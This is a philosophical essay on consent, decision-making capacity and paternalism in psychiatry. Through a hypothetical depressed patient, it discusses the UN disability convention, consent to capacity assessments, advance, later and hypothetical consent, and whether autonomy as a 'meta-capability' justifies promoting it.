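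Suppose Ruth says yes, and the psychiatrist takes every reasonable care in checking that she can decide but misses a subtle impairment. Under their model, unlike the others, her consent might still be valid, because validity depends on how fairly the parties dealt with each other. Alternatively, we could say that her consent was invalid but that nobody should blame him for relying on it. *Fair Consent Transactions and Ethical Pluralism* suggests that the insight behind the model may fit better with the view that several moral considerations, not just consent, determine whether an act is right. That view seems to describe the psychiatrist's mistake more clearly, since he has done nothing blameworthy but Ruth has still lost something.

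### Legal capacity for everyone

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, states must recognise that disabled people have *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and must give them access to any support they need to exercise it. Legal capacity includes both holding rights and exercising them, for example by signing a lease or consenting to an operation.

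In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the Convention interprets this article in a radical way. It distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, meaning a person's decision-making skills, and holds that a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. This rules out tests based on diagnosis or on the outcome of a decision, as well as functional tests like the one in England's Mental Capacity Act. The committee rejects functional tests because states apply them in a discriminatory way to disabled people. It also objects that using them presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind, and that anybody who fails is denied a basic right.

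If the committee is right, the power to consent doesn't depend on decision capacity. In effect, the committee proposes a status rule, like the rule about age, except that no adult is excluded because of a disability. Pugh notes that the Convention challenges the widely accepted link between the two kinds of capacity. He doesn't try to settle whether the link should be kept, but he thinks his own account gives it some indirect support.

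The charge of discrimination is strong against the English test, which counts an inability to decide only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes it. A man who can't weigh up a terrible investment because he is infatuated with the woman selling it keeps his authority to decide, while a man who can't weigh it up because of dementia may lose his. Parliament could make the test more equal by dropping the impairment condition, but assessors could then take decisions away from many more people.

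The committee wants states to replace substitute decisions with supported ones. A supporter might gather information, talk through the options or help the person express a choice. Ruth's sister could do all of this. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer gives one reason for asking for consent even from people who fall well short of full autonomy: asking may help them gain or keep the ability to decide. He adds that this can't be the whole reason, because it doesn't apply to someone with advancing dementia and no prospect of improvement. The Convention's appeal to equality does cover such a person.

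Critics first point to patients who can't express anything. An unconscious man can't consent, however much legal capacity he has, and no supporter can change that. The committee answers that when nobody can discover a person's will despite serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences, not on his best interests. Somebody else is still deciding, so the critics are right that support can't help here, but the standard for the decision is different. If the unconscious man had always refused blood transfusions on religious grounds, his relatives would have to ask what he would want, even if a transfusion would save him.

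Delusions are a harder problem. Suppose a man wants above all to live, but refuses antibiotics because he believes the nurses are poisoning him. His supporter spends an hour trying to reassure him, but fails. Article 12 requires states to respect his "rights, will and preferences", but his will and preferences now conflict. A defender of the Convention can say that giving him the antibiotics respects his will to live. But she then has to judge that the delusion is distorting his preference, which is very close to judging that he can't use or weigh the information. She could reply that she is only working out how to carry out his will, and is not removing his standing as a decision-maker. That difference matters in law, because he could still make all his other decisions, but it would matter much less to him while the nurses held him down to treat him.

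Supporters can also take over a person's decisions. Lillehammer describes an unusually generous person who is so anxious about saying no that others can exploit her just by asking. The Convention requires safeguards against undue influence, and the committee suggests looking for fear, aggression, threats, deception or manipulation in the relationship. A court can look for these signs without testing the disabled person's mind, and can apply the same standard to everybody, but this works less well when the influence is gentle. If Ruth's sister always finishes Ruth's sentences and Ruth always nods, the relationship may show no sign of fear or deceit, and a judge could hardly tell whose decision it was without finding out what Ruth can decide for herself.

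Most states have not gone as far as the committee asks. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely abolished guardianship for disabled adults, but many American states have passed laws on supported decision-making while generally keeping guardianship. The United Kingdom ratified the Convention in 2009 but has not made it part of domestic law, and England and Wales still use the functional test. The Mental Health Act 2025 gives psychiatric patients there more say in their treatment but keeps compulsory treatment. In October 2025 the UK Supreme Court heard argument about a proposal from Northern Ireland under which people who lack capacity to decide about their care could validly consent to confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings. This would separate valid consent from decision capacity, though only for one kind of decision.

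### What is left of the circle

We can avoid a circular definition by defining either decision capacity or consent without the other. We can list the abilities that make up decision capacity without mentioning consent. We can also explain consent as an autonomous authorisation, or adopt a rule about whose consent counts, without mentioning decision capacity. We then have to say how much ability is enough, or why we chose this rule over another.

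Faden and Beauchamp suggest a way of comparing rules. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, wrongly excludes fewer of them, and wrongly accepts fewer decisions that are not autonomous. Suppose that 80 out of 100 patients would give an autonomous authorisation and 20 would agree without doing so. With invented figures, two rules might perform like this:

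| | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous authorisations accepted | 60 | 78 |
| Autonomous authorisations wrongly excluded | 20 | 2 |
| Other decisions wrongly accepted | 2 | 12 |

The lenient rule does better on the first two counts and worse on the third, so the comparison doesn't tell us which to adopt. If each wrongful exclusion costs *N* and each wrongful acceptance costs *F*, the strict rule is better only when

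$$20N+2F<2N+12F,\quad\text{that is, when } F>1.8N$$

Nothing in the definition of consent tells us whether wrongly accepting a decision is nearly twice as bad as wrongly excluding one.

Theorists have offered several reasons for drawing the line in a particular place. Faden and Beauchamp want rules that make autonomous authorisations as likely as possible, while taking into account burdens on doctors and researchers and harm to patients' welfare. This reason refers to consent, but it isn't circular, because autonomous authorisation has its own conditions, separate from the rules. It would be circular if they wanted rules that captured as many *effective* consents as possible, because effective consents are those that satisfy the rules, whatever the rules are.

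Pugh says that in practice we have to balance patients' autonomy against the duty to protect them from harm. He bases this on the value of autonomy and welfare, not on anyone's consent. The committee's appeal to equality doesn't depend on consent either.

Whether Miller and Wertheimer's appeal to fairness relies on consent depends on what makes terms fair. If terms are fair because they share burdens and risks reasonably, consent plays no part. If they are fair because both parties would accept them, the appeal relies on hypothetical consent, and we need to know whose acceptance counts.

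The circle returns most clearly if someone defends a threshold by saying the public agreed to it. Faden and Beauchamp mention the old idea in political theory that governments get their authority from the consent of the people. But if citizens' consent justifies a law about who can consent, we have to know which citizens can give it. A legislature that excluded Carol from voting as well as from consenting to surgery could not cite the voters' agreement to justify excluding her.

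Someone who accepts the autonomy objective could also justify setting the threshold wherever it will produce the most self-direction over people's lives. This wouldn't be circular, and a hospital could in principle adopt such a threshold before it met any patients. But consent was meant to be a check on the objective, and here whose refusals count would depend on the objective. Ruth could refuse only if letting people like her refuse tended to increase total self-direction.

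## Who can authorise a change to a person's own capacity?

Suppose a hospital has fixed in advance how much ability Ruth needs to consent. Her psychiatrist still has to test whether she has it, and the test is itself something done to her. Koch (2019), in *The Paradox of Consent for Capacity Assessments*, asks whether the psychiatrist needs her consent for the test too. On the predominant view, he only has to tell her about it. Koch argues that doctors have an ethical duty to get the patient's express consent, and points out that this is paradoxical because the doctor needs consent to assess whether the patient is able to consent.

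### Consent to being tested

If Ruth agrees to the test, her consent seems to count only if she was able to give it, and nobody has checked whether she was. A preliminary test of that ability would also need her consent, so the psychiatrist could never start testing.

Koch's practical remedy is *double consent*, from both the patient and her health care representative. If Ruth can consent, her own agreement is enough, and if she can't, the representative's agreement takes its place. The psychiatrist doesn't know which is true, but with both agreements he has permission either way. This doesn't help if the two disagree. If Ruth's sister says yes and Ruth says no, he has permission only if Ruth lacks capacity, which is what he wanted to find out. *Focusing on Partnership in the Context of Limited Decision-Making Capacity* (2019), a published reply, emphasises partnership. That probably suits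 patients who would take part willingly once somebody explained the assessment, but Ruth may not want to take part at all.

The regress is less serious than it looks, because capacity is specific to a decision. Agreeing to an hour of questions usually takes less understanding than deciding about treatment, so Ruth might validly agree to a test she then fails. But O'Keeffe and Donnelly (2024), in *Informed consent for capacity assessment*, argue that the patient still needs to know why somebody doubts her capacity, that she may refuse the assessment, and that she could lose the right to make certain decisions. Because of this risk, they regard a formal assessment as a separate intervention that needs its own consent.

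Neither the English nor the Irish capacity Act mentions consent to assessment. Ireland's Code of Practice requires consent, and the assessor must tell the person that she can refuse or stop at any stage. England's Code says that nobody should be forced to undergo an assessment, but it doesn't require the assessor to tell the person this. English case law goes a little further. O'Keeffe and Donnelly describe J, who was nearly eighteen and wanted to live with his mother, against the advice of social services. An assessor concluded that he lacked capacity to decide this. Mr Justice Hayden thought that nobody had properly explained the purpose of the assessment to J, and called this "probably fatal to any conclusion". J fiercely resented state interference, so the judge would have expected him to protest loudly if he had understood the purpose, but the assessor had recorded no protest.

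An honest explanation of a capacity assessment gives some patients a good reason to refuse it. The psychiatrist would have to tell Ruth that if he finds she lacks capacity, he will try to give her the treatment she has turned down. O'Keeffe and Donnelly think refusing can be obviously rational for someone in her position, and they cite Spike's remark that a patient's refusal to talk to a psychiatrist may even be evidence of capacity.

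Both Codes distinguish patients who refuse an assessment from patients who can't consent to one. The assessor has to respect a refusal, but may normally assess someone who can't consent, as long as that person doesn't object and the assessment is in her interests. Under the Irish Code, the assessor also considers whether the assessment could wait. O'Keeffe and Donnelly prefer the Irish wording, partly because the English Code starts from the assumption that a person nobody has assessed lacks capacity.

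The law presumes that Ruth has capacity until somebody shows otherwise. If this presumption ruled out looking for evidence against it, nobody could ever rebut it. O'Keeffe and Donnelly adopt a solution from Isabel Astrachan and colleagues, who hold that sufficient evidence of incapacity *suspends* the presumption. The person's capacity is then an open question, and the inquiry continues until the evidence restores or defeats the presumption. Refusing to be assessed isn't enough to suspend it, but other evidence may be. In an Irish case about JD, a nineteen-year-old with bipolar disorder, the judge drew on twenty months of evidence about his behaviour, including his failure to take his medicine consistently. She treated this evidence as part of the assessment of his capacity rather than a substitute for it.

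So Koch's paradox is manageable, because a judge can sometimes reach a conclusion about Ruth's abilities from evidence that Ruth never agreed to supply. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes Joel Feinberg's view of paternalism, which similarly allows a temporary intervention to establish whether someone is harming herself voluntarily. Treating Ruth is harder to defend in this way, because the psychiatrist would be changing her abilities rather than finding out what they are.

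### People who can't authorise it yet

Parents change their children's capacities all the time without needing the children's consent. Husak's *Paternalism and Consent* begins with Billy, a four-year-old who skips his vegetables and eats only his ice cream, although his father has explained why he should eat both. The father doesn't need Billy's consent to change the menu, and he wouldn't need it to teach Billy to read. So consent can't be the only thing that justifies giving someone an ability.

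Ruth is different because she has already been an adult with views of her own. If she lacks capacity now, she can't waive her claim against treatment, and by the time she can waive it the treatment will be over. An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion is in the same position, except that he isn't objecting. Philosophers who still want to rely on consent in such cases have looked for it before the treatment, after it, or in what the patient would have said.

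### Consent given in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will enchant him. Dworkin says in *Paternalism* (1972) that the crew may refuse his pleas even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against.

Medicine has two versions of this. An advance directive is a set of instructions about future care that a person writes while she has capacity, to take effect if she loses it. A Ulysses arrangement is a directive in which she asks others to treat her during a future episode of illness even if she objects at the time. Both avoid the circle because she consents while she has capacity and before the treatment has affected her. She may need to prove her capacity first, as in Ireland, where she must have an assessment before she can create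 an enduring power of attorney. But O'Keeffe and Donnelly point out that the assessment clearly benefits her in this case, because she wants the arrangement and can't have it otherwise.

Somebody then has to decide when the arrangement applies. Odysseus made this easy for his crew by predicting what he would say, why he would say it and roughly where the danger would end. A patient with bipolar disorder can be nearly as precise. She might write that if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her savings, her doctor should treat her for up to three weeks, whatever she says. But depression often comes on slowly, and a doctor may find it hard to tell it from an ordinary change of mind.

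It is also unclear why the earlier decision should always win. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, reports Feinberg's proposal that we follow whichever decision was most voluntary, and perhaps the earlier one in a tie. Chwang doubts that this always works. He imagines a creature that likes wearing its red hat but, in the only five lucid minutes of its life, forbids the hat for ever. He also asks whether a patient's request to be killed, made when she was well, really permits anyone to kill her once she is mildly senile and wants to live.

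A Ulysses arrangement for treatment is easier to defend than a directive for euthanasia because a patient who recovers can cancel it, just as the crew untie Odysseus once the ship has passed the Sirens. But Ruth left no instructions before she became ill, though she can write some for next time if she recovers. Her sister may remember that Ruth used to follow her doctor's advice, but that is only evidence of what Ruth would have wanted.

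### Consent given afterwards

Dworkin describes paternalism towards children as a parent's wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restrictions. He calls this later acceptance *future-oriented consent*. Carter (1977) extended the approach in *Justifying Paternalism*, making actual consent the basis of a condition she considered both necessary and sufficient for justified paternalism.

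Critics found it mysterious that consent could waive a claim somebody had already violated. Chwang replies that they confuse later consent with gratitude. Suppose a gang knocks you out, you miss your flight, and the plane explodes. You are glad you missed it, but you can still demand compensation. To consent afterwards, on Chwang's account, you must *not mind* what the gang did, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, though you needn't have wanted it. Ruth might therefore enjoy her allotment again without consenting afterwards, because she might still want an apology. Similarly, the Swedish psychiatrist who predicted that his patient would want the medicine once he was better was predicting approval, not necessarily consent.

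Another objection is that the patient may die before she can consent, so whether the psychiatrist acted permissibly would depend on luck. Chwang answers that prior consent has the same weakness, since a surgeon may operate because someone has tricked her into believing that the patient agreed. Luck can affect whether prior and later consent justify an act if we judge by the facts, but not if we judge by reasonable expectations.

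The parallel seems fair, but it doesn't give Ruth's psychiatrist much authority. Chwang accepts that if we judge by expectations, the power strictly speaking comes from the justified expectation of consent rather than from consent itself. The psychiatrist would then be setting his own prediction against Ruth's refusal. If we judge by the facts, he can't know until afterwards whether he had permission. Ruth can protect herself by withholding consent before an operation, but in either case her later consent comes too late to stop him, and she can only decide whether to complain.

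In Mill's example, an officer seizes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge because there is no time to warn him. Chwang thinks the man's later consent explains why the officer may do this. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* gives what seems a better explanation, that the man's ignorance justifies restricting his freedom temporarily. The officer acted rightly even if the man is quarrelsome and sues him rather than consenting.

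Later consent also raises the question of when to ask. Ruth might approve of her treatment after six months and regret it after five years. Chwang says, reasonably, that people also change their minds before an intervention. But if the psychiatrist may choose the date, he can ask while she is still relieved to be feeling better.

Chwang himself discusses the case that most undermines applying his view to Ruth. Don Juan has sex with unwilling women because he justifiably expects each of them to consent afterwards. Chwang grants, at least for the sake of argument, that this is wrong. He says this is because refusal at the time often outweighs earlier or later consent when something as intimate as sex is at stake. Forcibly changing how Ruth thinks and feels is surely intimate too, so her refusal should have similar weight, at least if she has capacity.

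### What the patient would have said

Nobody asks an unconscious patient to approve of his transfusion in advance. His doctors say that he would have agreed. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends this kind of appeal against two objections. One is that consent is a power, and a power has its usual effect only when someone exercises it. A runner who would have won under other conditions doesn't get the medal. The other objection is that hypothetical consent does no work:

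1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would have consented.
2. He would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of the underlying reasons, and we can leave hypothetical consent out of the justification.

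Enoch's answer depends on separating two concerns that we group under autonomy. These are *sovereignty*, which is roughly having the final say over one's own affairs, and *nonalienation*, which is roughly living a life that isn't at odds with one's deepest commitments. Enoch argues that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. To explain when hypothetical consent matters, he draws on Frankfurt's idea of endorsement and asks how deep a commitment is and how central it is to the person's self.

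An example makes the distinction plausible. Two unconscious patients need blood, and one is a devout Jehovah's Witness. Neither has exercised any power, so sovereignty doesn't distinguish them. But giving the Witness blood would go against something she has built her life around. It makes sense to ask what she would have said, even though her answer wouldn't be consent.

The question is harder to ask about Ruth. Without depression she wouldn't need the treatment, so she wouldn't consent to it. We have to ask what Ruth, when well, would want for herself if she were depressed. Her sister may have a good idea of the answer. Ruth loved teaching and arguing, which is a reason to think she would want to be able to do them again. But she might always have dreaded psychiatrists, in which case her present fear would be an old commitment rather than a symptom.

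Ruth is also refusing, unlike the unconscious patients. Enoch does include a refusal in his version of Mill's bridge, but the walker there doesn't know that the bridge is unstable. Ruth knows the facts about her treatment, so she is more like a driver in Dworkin's paper who knows the risks of not wearing a seat belt and thinks fastening it is too much trouble. Dworkin is inclined to call the driver's weighing irrational, but he notes that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. He also warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept can be a disguised disagreement about values.

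Dworkin proposes that fully rational people would agree to certain restrictions as a kind of insurance against their own lapses. He mentions depression and suggests an enforced waiting period before suicide. This argument is weaker for Ruth because she can reverse her refusal next week, whereas suicide is irreversible. He also thinks people would be most likely to accept paternalism that preserves or improves their ability to consider and carry out their own decisions, which counts in favour of treating her. But he is describing what people might let a legislature do within narrow limits, which is very different from Ruth herself giving permission.

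### When the treatment produces the approval

All this assumes that Ruth's later view would be worth taking into account. If a scientist brainwashes passers-by into approving of the brainwashing, their approval plainly doesn't justify it. For adults, Chwang suggests giving more weight to the opinion they held before the brainwashing. But young children had no earlier opinion, and their parents give them many of the values by which they later judge their upbringing. Chwang wants to distinguish good upbringing from indoctrination by asking whether the cause of the approval bypassed the child's rational faculties, but he leaves the details to others.

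Part of the problem is about evidence. Let "right" mean that the treatment served what Ruth cared about before she fell ill, and suppose that we think this as likely as not. Suppose also that she would approve afterwards with probability 0.9 if the treatment was right and 0.3 if it wasn't. If she approves,

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{approves})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.3\times0.5}=0.75$$

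Her approval has raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose that the treatment makes patients so agreeable that she would approve with probability 0.95 in either case. Her approval then leaves the probability at 0.5, so we learn nothing from asking her.

A helper who aims at later approval makes this worse, because he will prefer whichever treatment produces the most approval. If 70 out of 100 patients approve of a drug that clears their minds, and 95 approve of one that leaves them placid, he should give Ruth the second drug. He can do this without being dishonest, simply by using approval as his measure of success.

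Historical tests help to some extent. Christman's has the same problem here as with Len's hypnotist, because a thorough enough treatment would also change how Ruth felt about having had it. A test based on bypassing, like Mele's or Chwang's, avoids that problem but creates another. An antidepressant acts on the brain without giving the patient a reason, so on a simple version of the test, no approval it led to could be her own, even if she had asked for the drug. A better version would separate treatments that repair her ability to judge from treatments that supply the judgement. A drug that lets Ruth concentrate on a letter again repairs her ability to judge, and she can use her concentration to write to the psychiatrist and complain.

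Koenig (2012) similarly holds that an intervention must stay within the options the person is likely to consent to, and that it must aim to restore her abilities until she can give valid consent afterwards. If she can validly consent to what happened, she can presumably also refuse. Some patients in the follow-up studies that Sjöstrand and colleagues mention disapproved of their treatment, which is slightly reassuring because it suggests that such treatment doesn't simply produce approval. But their disapproval also makes it harder for a psychiatrist to predict that Ruth will approve.

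He might object that her illness produced her refusal too. This may be true, and leaving her untreated will also affect what she later thinks. The illness's influence is a good reason to give her refusal less weight, but even an invalid refusal does not count as consent.

### What an independent judge can add

A judge or tribunal could deal with some of these problems. A judge who isn't treating Ruth doesn't need her gratitude and can refuse to let the psychiatrist choose when to ask for her approval. The judge can also hear from people who knew her before she was ill, whose evidence doesn't come from the treatment. For legislation, Dworkin also requires the authorities to meet a heavy burden of proof and use the least restrictive alternative, even if it is expensive. A judge could apply both requirements to a single patient.

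He can't exercise Ruth's own power to consent, though. His authority comes from the law, as the father's authority over Billy comes from being his parent. He also needs a standard to apply. If he asks only whether Ruth will be glad afterwards, he faces the same problem as the psychiatrist. If he asks only what would give her the most self-direction, he is applying the objective that consent was meant to check.

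He could ask instead whether Ruth lacks capacity, on evidence other than her refusal. If she has capacity, he should respect her refusal. If she lacks it, he could ask whether the treatment fits commitments she had before she became ill, and whether anyone has seriously tried something gentler, such as talking therapy or regular visits from her sister. Since Ruth's life is not in danger and the evidence that involuntary treatment works is inconclusive, he would have good reason to insist on trying the gentler options first.

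If these failed and the evidence about her earlier life was clear, he might be justified in allowing treatment for a limited period. He would have to say that his reasons were those commitments and her welfare, and that Ruth had not authorised it. He should also arrange for someone other than her psychiatrist to ask her about it later. If she had recovered capacity by then and wanted the treatment to stop, it would have to stop, even if she was likely to become ill again without it.

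## Does calling autonomy a meta-capability justify promoting it?

Since nobody can claim that Ruth has authorised her treatment, a defender of the autonomy objective might try to justify it without relying on her consent. Ruth may want her old job, her allotment or a quiet life, but she will need to judge for herself to pursue any of these. Her ability to judge would then differ from the other goods a helper might pick for her, because she needs it to choose among them, and so restoring it would seem to impose nothing on her.

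Some writers make this point by calling autonomy a *meta-capability*. The term comes from the capability approach, a family of theories that assess people's lives by what they are really able to do and be.

### Capabilities and functionings

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, pioneered the capability approach in the 1970s because he thought neither resources nor happiness showed how well someone's life was going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes his example of two people who own the same things, one of whom has a disability. She can do less with them, and after paying for a wheelchair she has less money left for everything else. Measuring happiness might hide this disadvantage, because people who live with very little often learn to expect little.

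In Sen's approach, a *functioning* is something a person does or is, such as voting or being well fed. A *capability* is her real opportunity to achieve a functioning if she chooses to. A woman who has the right to vote still lacks the capability to vote if the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport. If she could easily get there but stays at home, she has the capability without the functioning.

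Most capabilities depend on the person herself as well as her circumstances. In an example from Imants Latkovskis's thesis, *Capabilities, autonomy, and education*, someone can cycle only if she has access to a bicycle, knows how to ride it and lives where cycling is legal. Even then, a Victorian woman might have avoided cycling because people thought it was unfeminine and bad for her health.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned the approach into a partial theory of justice. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, she wants national constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and practical reason. A government can't make up for a shortage of one by providing more of another. Nussbaum says that practical reason (the ability to form one's own idea of a good life) and affiliation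 (the capability for social life) "organize and suffuse" the rest. Ruth, for instance, gets enough to eat, but other people decide when she eats, so she hardly uses her own practical reason in eating.

Nussbaum stops short of saying that everybody must value autonomy. She would respect people who prefer to live under an authoritarian religion, as long as they have certain basic opportunities and can leave.

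### A capability for using capabilities

Latkovskis doubts that being able to leave is enough. He imagines a member of a religious commune whose leader has undermined the member's self-esteem until even the thought of leaving frightens him. Nobody would physically stop him, but he has no meaningful option of leaving. Latkovskis thinks capability theorists need an account of autonomy to explain what has gone wrong.

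He defines a meta-capability as a capability that ranges over the exercise of other capabilities rather than functionings. He adapts this from Colburn's idea of a second-order value, which leaves a blank for each person to fill. For example, a woman's capability for artistic expression gives her the opportunity to express herself artistically, and her capability for autonomy lets her decide whether such opportunities matter to her and use them accordingly.

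Latkovskis says autonomy consists of seven skills, a list he borrows from the philosopher Diana Meyers. They cover introspection, communication, memory, imagination, reasoning, "self-nurturing" (recovering from setbacks and keeping a sense that one's projects are worthwhile) and volition (resisting pressure and sticking to one's values). He adds that people need relationships of respect and equality to develop and use these skills.

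His theory of justice has two steps:

1. Governments must secure the meta-capability of autonomy for everyone, by teaching the skills and dismantling social practices that damage them.
2. Governments must then provide opportunities to use it in six areas of life: health, politics, knowledge, relationships, self-expression and work. People decide for themselves which opportunities in each area are worth having.

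The first step has *lexical priority*, which means that no amount of progress on the second can make up for neglecting it. We can reconstruct the defence of this order as an argument:

1. A person exercises her other capabilities as her own only if she does so through her own judgement.
2. The capability for judgement is constitutive of exercising them in this way. It is part of what such exercise is, and not merely an aid to it.
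3. We should secure whatever is constitutive of exercising all the other capabilities before we secure the others.
4. Securing the capability for judgement favours no particular way of life.
5. So we should secure it first, and we can do so without favouring any way of life.

### Is judgement part of every other capability?

Premise 1 is plausible for large choices but less so for small ones. If Ruth went back to teaching only because her sister had filled in the forms and driven her there, the job would hardly be her choice. But Len eats his sandwich at one o'clock because the bus timetable gives him a break then, and this doesn't make his lunch any worse. Latkovskis similarly says that he might want to make his own decisions about health and hobbies but be content to leave religion to his partner. The premise should therefore be limited to the claim that a person's own judgement must play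 some part, perhaps just in deciding whom to rely on.

Put like that, the premise is nearly true by definition, because exercising a capability "as one's own" means little more than exercising it by one's own judgement. But we can't learn from a definition how much using one's own judgement matters. Latkovskis acknowledges that he offers no independent argument for the value of autonomy. He argues instead that anyone who wants justice to secure capabilities, and not just functionings, already cares about people choosing for themselves. This seems a fair reading of Sen and Nussbaum, but it gives someone who measures lives by happiness no reason to change her mind.

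Premise 2 relies on the difference between a part of an activity and a precondition for it. Choosing a move is part of playing chess, while breathing is only a precondition. Similarly, the act of judging is part of taking up a career autonomously, but the ability to judge is a precondition for that act, so a helper who secures the ability may find that the person seldom uses it. The premise is therefore slightly wrong as stated, and the correction matters later for the autonomy objective.

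We might also doubt that autonomy is a capability at all. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, warns that "not everything that is important is a capability". Her example is Breena Holland's claim that the environment's ecological functioning is a meta-capability because all of Nussbaum's capabilities depend on it. Robeyns agrees that people can't live without a working environment and that nothing could replace it, but she would call it a precondition, because an ecosystem is not an opportunity for anyone to do or be something.

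Autonomy does better than an ecosystem on this test, since working out how to live is something a person does. Yet Latkovskis also says that exercising autonomous judgement is not a specific activity. If someone asked him what his friend Joel had been up to since university, and he answered that Joel had been living autonomously, the questioner would still want to know what Joel had been doing. If judging isn't a doing or a being, then Robeyns's warning applies to autonomy too. If it is one, autonomy is an ordinary capability with an unusual subject matter, the person's other capabilities. The defence can accept this, but autonomy then looks less special than the prefix "meta-" suggests.

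Calling something a capability doesn't show that it is worth promoting, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some theorists define the term neutrally, so that it also covers the ability to kill or to pollute. On such a definition, a swindler who acquired more imagination and a stronger will would have more of the meta-capability and be better at swindling. Latkovskis can exclude the swindler because he considers only reasonable ideas of the good life, but that restriction comes from his liberalism, not from the idea of a meta-capability.

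People who agree on the label can also use it to measure different things. *Measuring the Meta-Capability of Agency* (2018) looks for a theoretical basis for an indicator of responsibility. In the everyday sense, a woman who raises three younger brothers because nobody else will has a great deal of responsibility, although she may have chosen very little of it.

### What should come first?

Even if judgement is part of every autonomous choice, it doesn't follow that we should secure it before anything else. Suppose a ministry can either teach reasoning to a hundred pupils who fall just short of the level they need or feed ten thousand hungry ones. Strict lexical priority requires it to teach the hundred. Latkovskis could reply that hungry children can't learn to reason, so feeding them belongs to the first step. But then the first step also includes medicine, housing and much of what he left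 for the second, and the order of the steps makes little practical difference.

Autonomy also has a rival, since Venkatapuram (2012) argues in *Health, Vital Goals, and Central Human Capabilities* that *health* is the meta-capability. He starts from the Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt's view that a person is healthy if she can achieve the goals she needs for minimal long-term happiness. She needn't be able to achieve them immediately. A farmer who moves from Africa to a Nordic country may at first be unable to achieve her goals, but she is healthy if she can learn how.

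Venkatapuram defines health as the overarching capability to achieve Nussbaum's ten capabilities, which replace the personal goals in Nordenfelt's account. Practical reason is only one of the ten. Under this definition, an ambitious high jumper who never succeeds counts as disappointed rather than unhealthy, provided she has enough of the ten capabilities. Venkatapuram concludes that citizens' health is the first priority of social justice.

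Latkovskis answers that health is one area of well-being and doesn't constitute or enable the pursuit of the rest. That may be true if health means the absence of disease, but Venkatapuram rejects that meaning. He defines health as the ability to achieve everything on his list, so health enables a person to achieve those things by definition. But that ability doesn't sound much like health. The list includes control over one's political environment, and it would be odd to call a woman unhealthy because her government won't let her vote. Selgelid, in *Capabilities and incapabilities of the capabilities approach to health justice*, similarly objects that Venkatapuram fails to connect the capabilities clearly with health.

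So the case for health is not very strong, but it still causes difficulty for premise 3. If a capability earns first place because the others rely on it, ordinary good health has a claim as well as judgement. Each also relies on the other. Ruth's illness weakens her judgement, and a person whose judgement is weak may neglect her health. The proposals also use "meta-capability" for different relations:

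| Who proposes it | The meta-capability | Its relation to other capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latkovskis | Autonomy | Governs how a person selects and uses them |
| Venkatapuram | Health | Enables her to achieve a basic set of them |
| Holland | The environment's ecological functioning | Supplies conditions without which nobody would have any |

Only the first of these relations has much to do with whose choice it is. That helps Latkovskis explain why autonomy matters in a distinctive way, but it doesn't show that the ministry should put the lessons before the food.

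Rutger Claassen puts agency first in a different way. In *An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* (2017), he argues that the basic capabilities are those people need to move freely and autonomously between social practices, such as a religion, a profession or a form of marriage. He calls this *navigational agency*. A woman who plays the part of a wife as her community understands it has *participational* agency. She also has navigational agency if she can leave the marriage or try to change what being a wife involves. In *Capabilities in a Just Society*, Claassen says that navigational agency requires three sets of capabilities: for empowerment in civil society, for a decent level of subsistence and for political participation.

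Choosing one central capability makes it easier to decide which claims the state should meet. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* points out that once theorists start naming capabilities, it is hard to know where to stop, and a keen skier might ask the state for lift passes. Claassen can assess that request by asking whether the skier needs the passes for navigational agency.

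He gives this agency priority because he thinks people have a right to it. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer of his book *Capabilities in a Just Society* summarises the argument as follows: rational people who merely take part in social practices must, if they reflect, come to see themselves as able to move between them, and so claim a right to do so. The reviewer isn't sure why they *must*, and it is hard to see what mistake a contented villager makes if she reflects and still thinks of herself only as a villager. In *The Foundations of Capability Theory. Comparing Nussbaum and Gewirth*, Claassen and Düwell (2013) find a related argument in the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that all agents have rights to the protection of whatever their agency requires.

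A right would be a better basis for priority than premise 3, since we often think rights come before other benefits. But the holder of a right can usually decide whether to insist on it. If Ruth has a right to help in recovering her agency, the psychiatrist must offer that help, but it doesn't follow that he may force it on her.

### Does the first step take sides?

Premise 4 gives the defence most of its appeal, and Latkovskis considers three objections that bear on it.

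Latkovskis takes the *subordination objection* from Nussbaum, who directed it at Joseph Raz. The objection is that a state that officially values autonomy tells citizens who live under religious or military authority that their lives are worth less than other people's. Latkovskis answers that the insult comes from Raz's further claims that the state should promote valuable options and that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good ends. Latkovskis accepts neither claim. He also separates autonomy from what Colburn calls *autarchy*, meaning independence from other people. Someone who takes a vow of obedience gives up autarchy, but she does so autonomously if she has thought about it properly.

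This reply works for the monk who took his vow after years of thought, but not for a man who was born in a strict religious community and has never considered living anywhere else. Latkovskis holds that exercising autonomous choice is necessary for a good life, so on his view this man's life lacks something it needs. He says elsewhere that a life steered by convention need not be bad and may well contain autonomy. It does contain autonomy if the man has chosen to follow convention, but not if he has never thought about it. A state that adopted the theory would be implying that such men's lives are lacking, and many of them would reject that.

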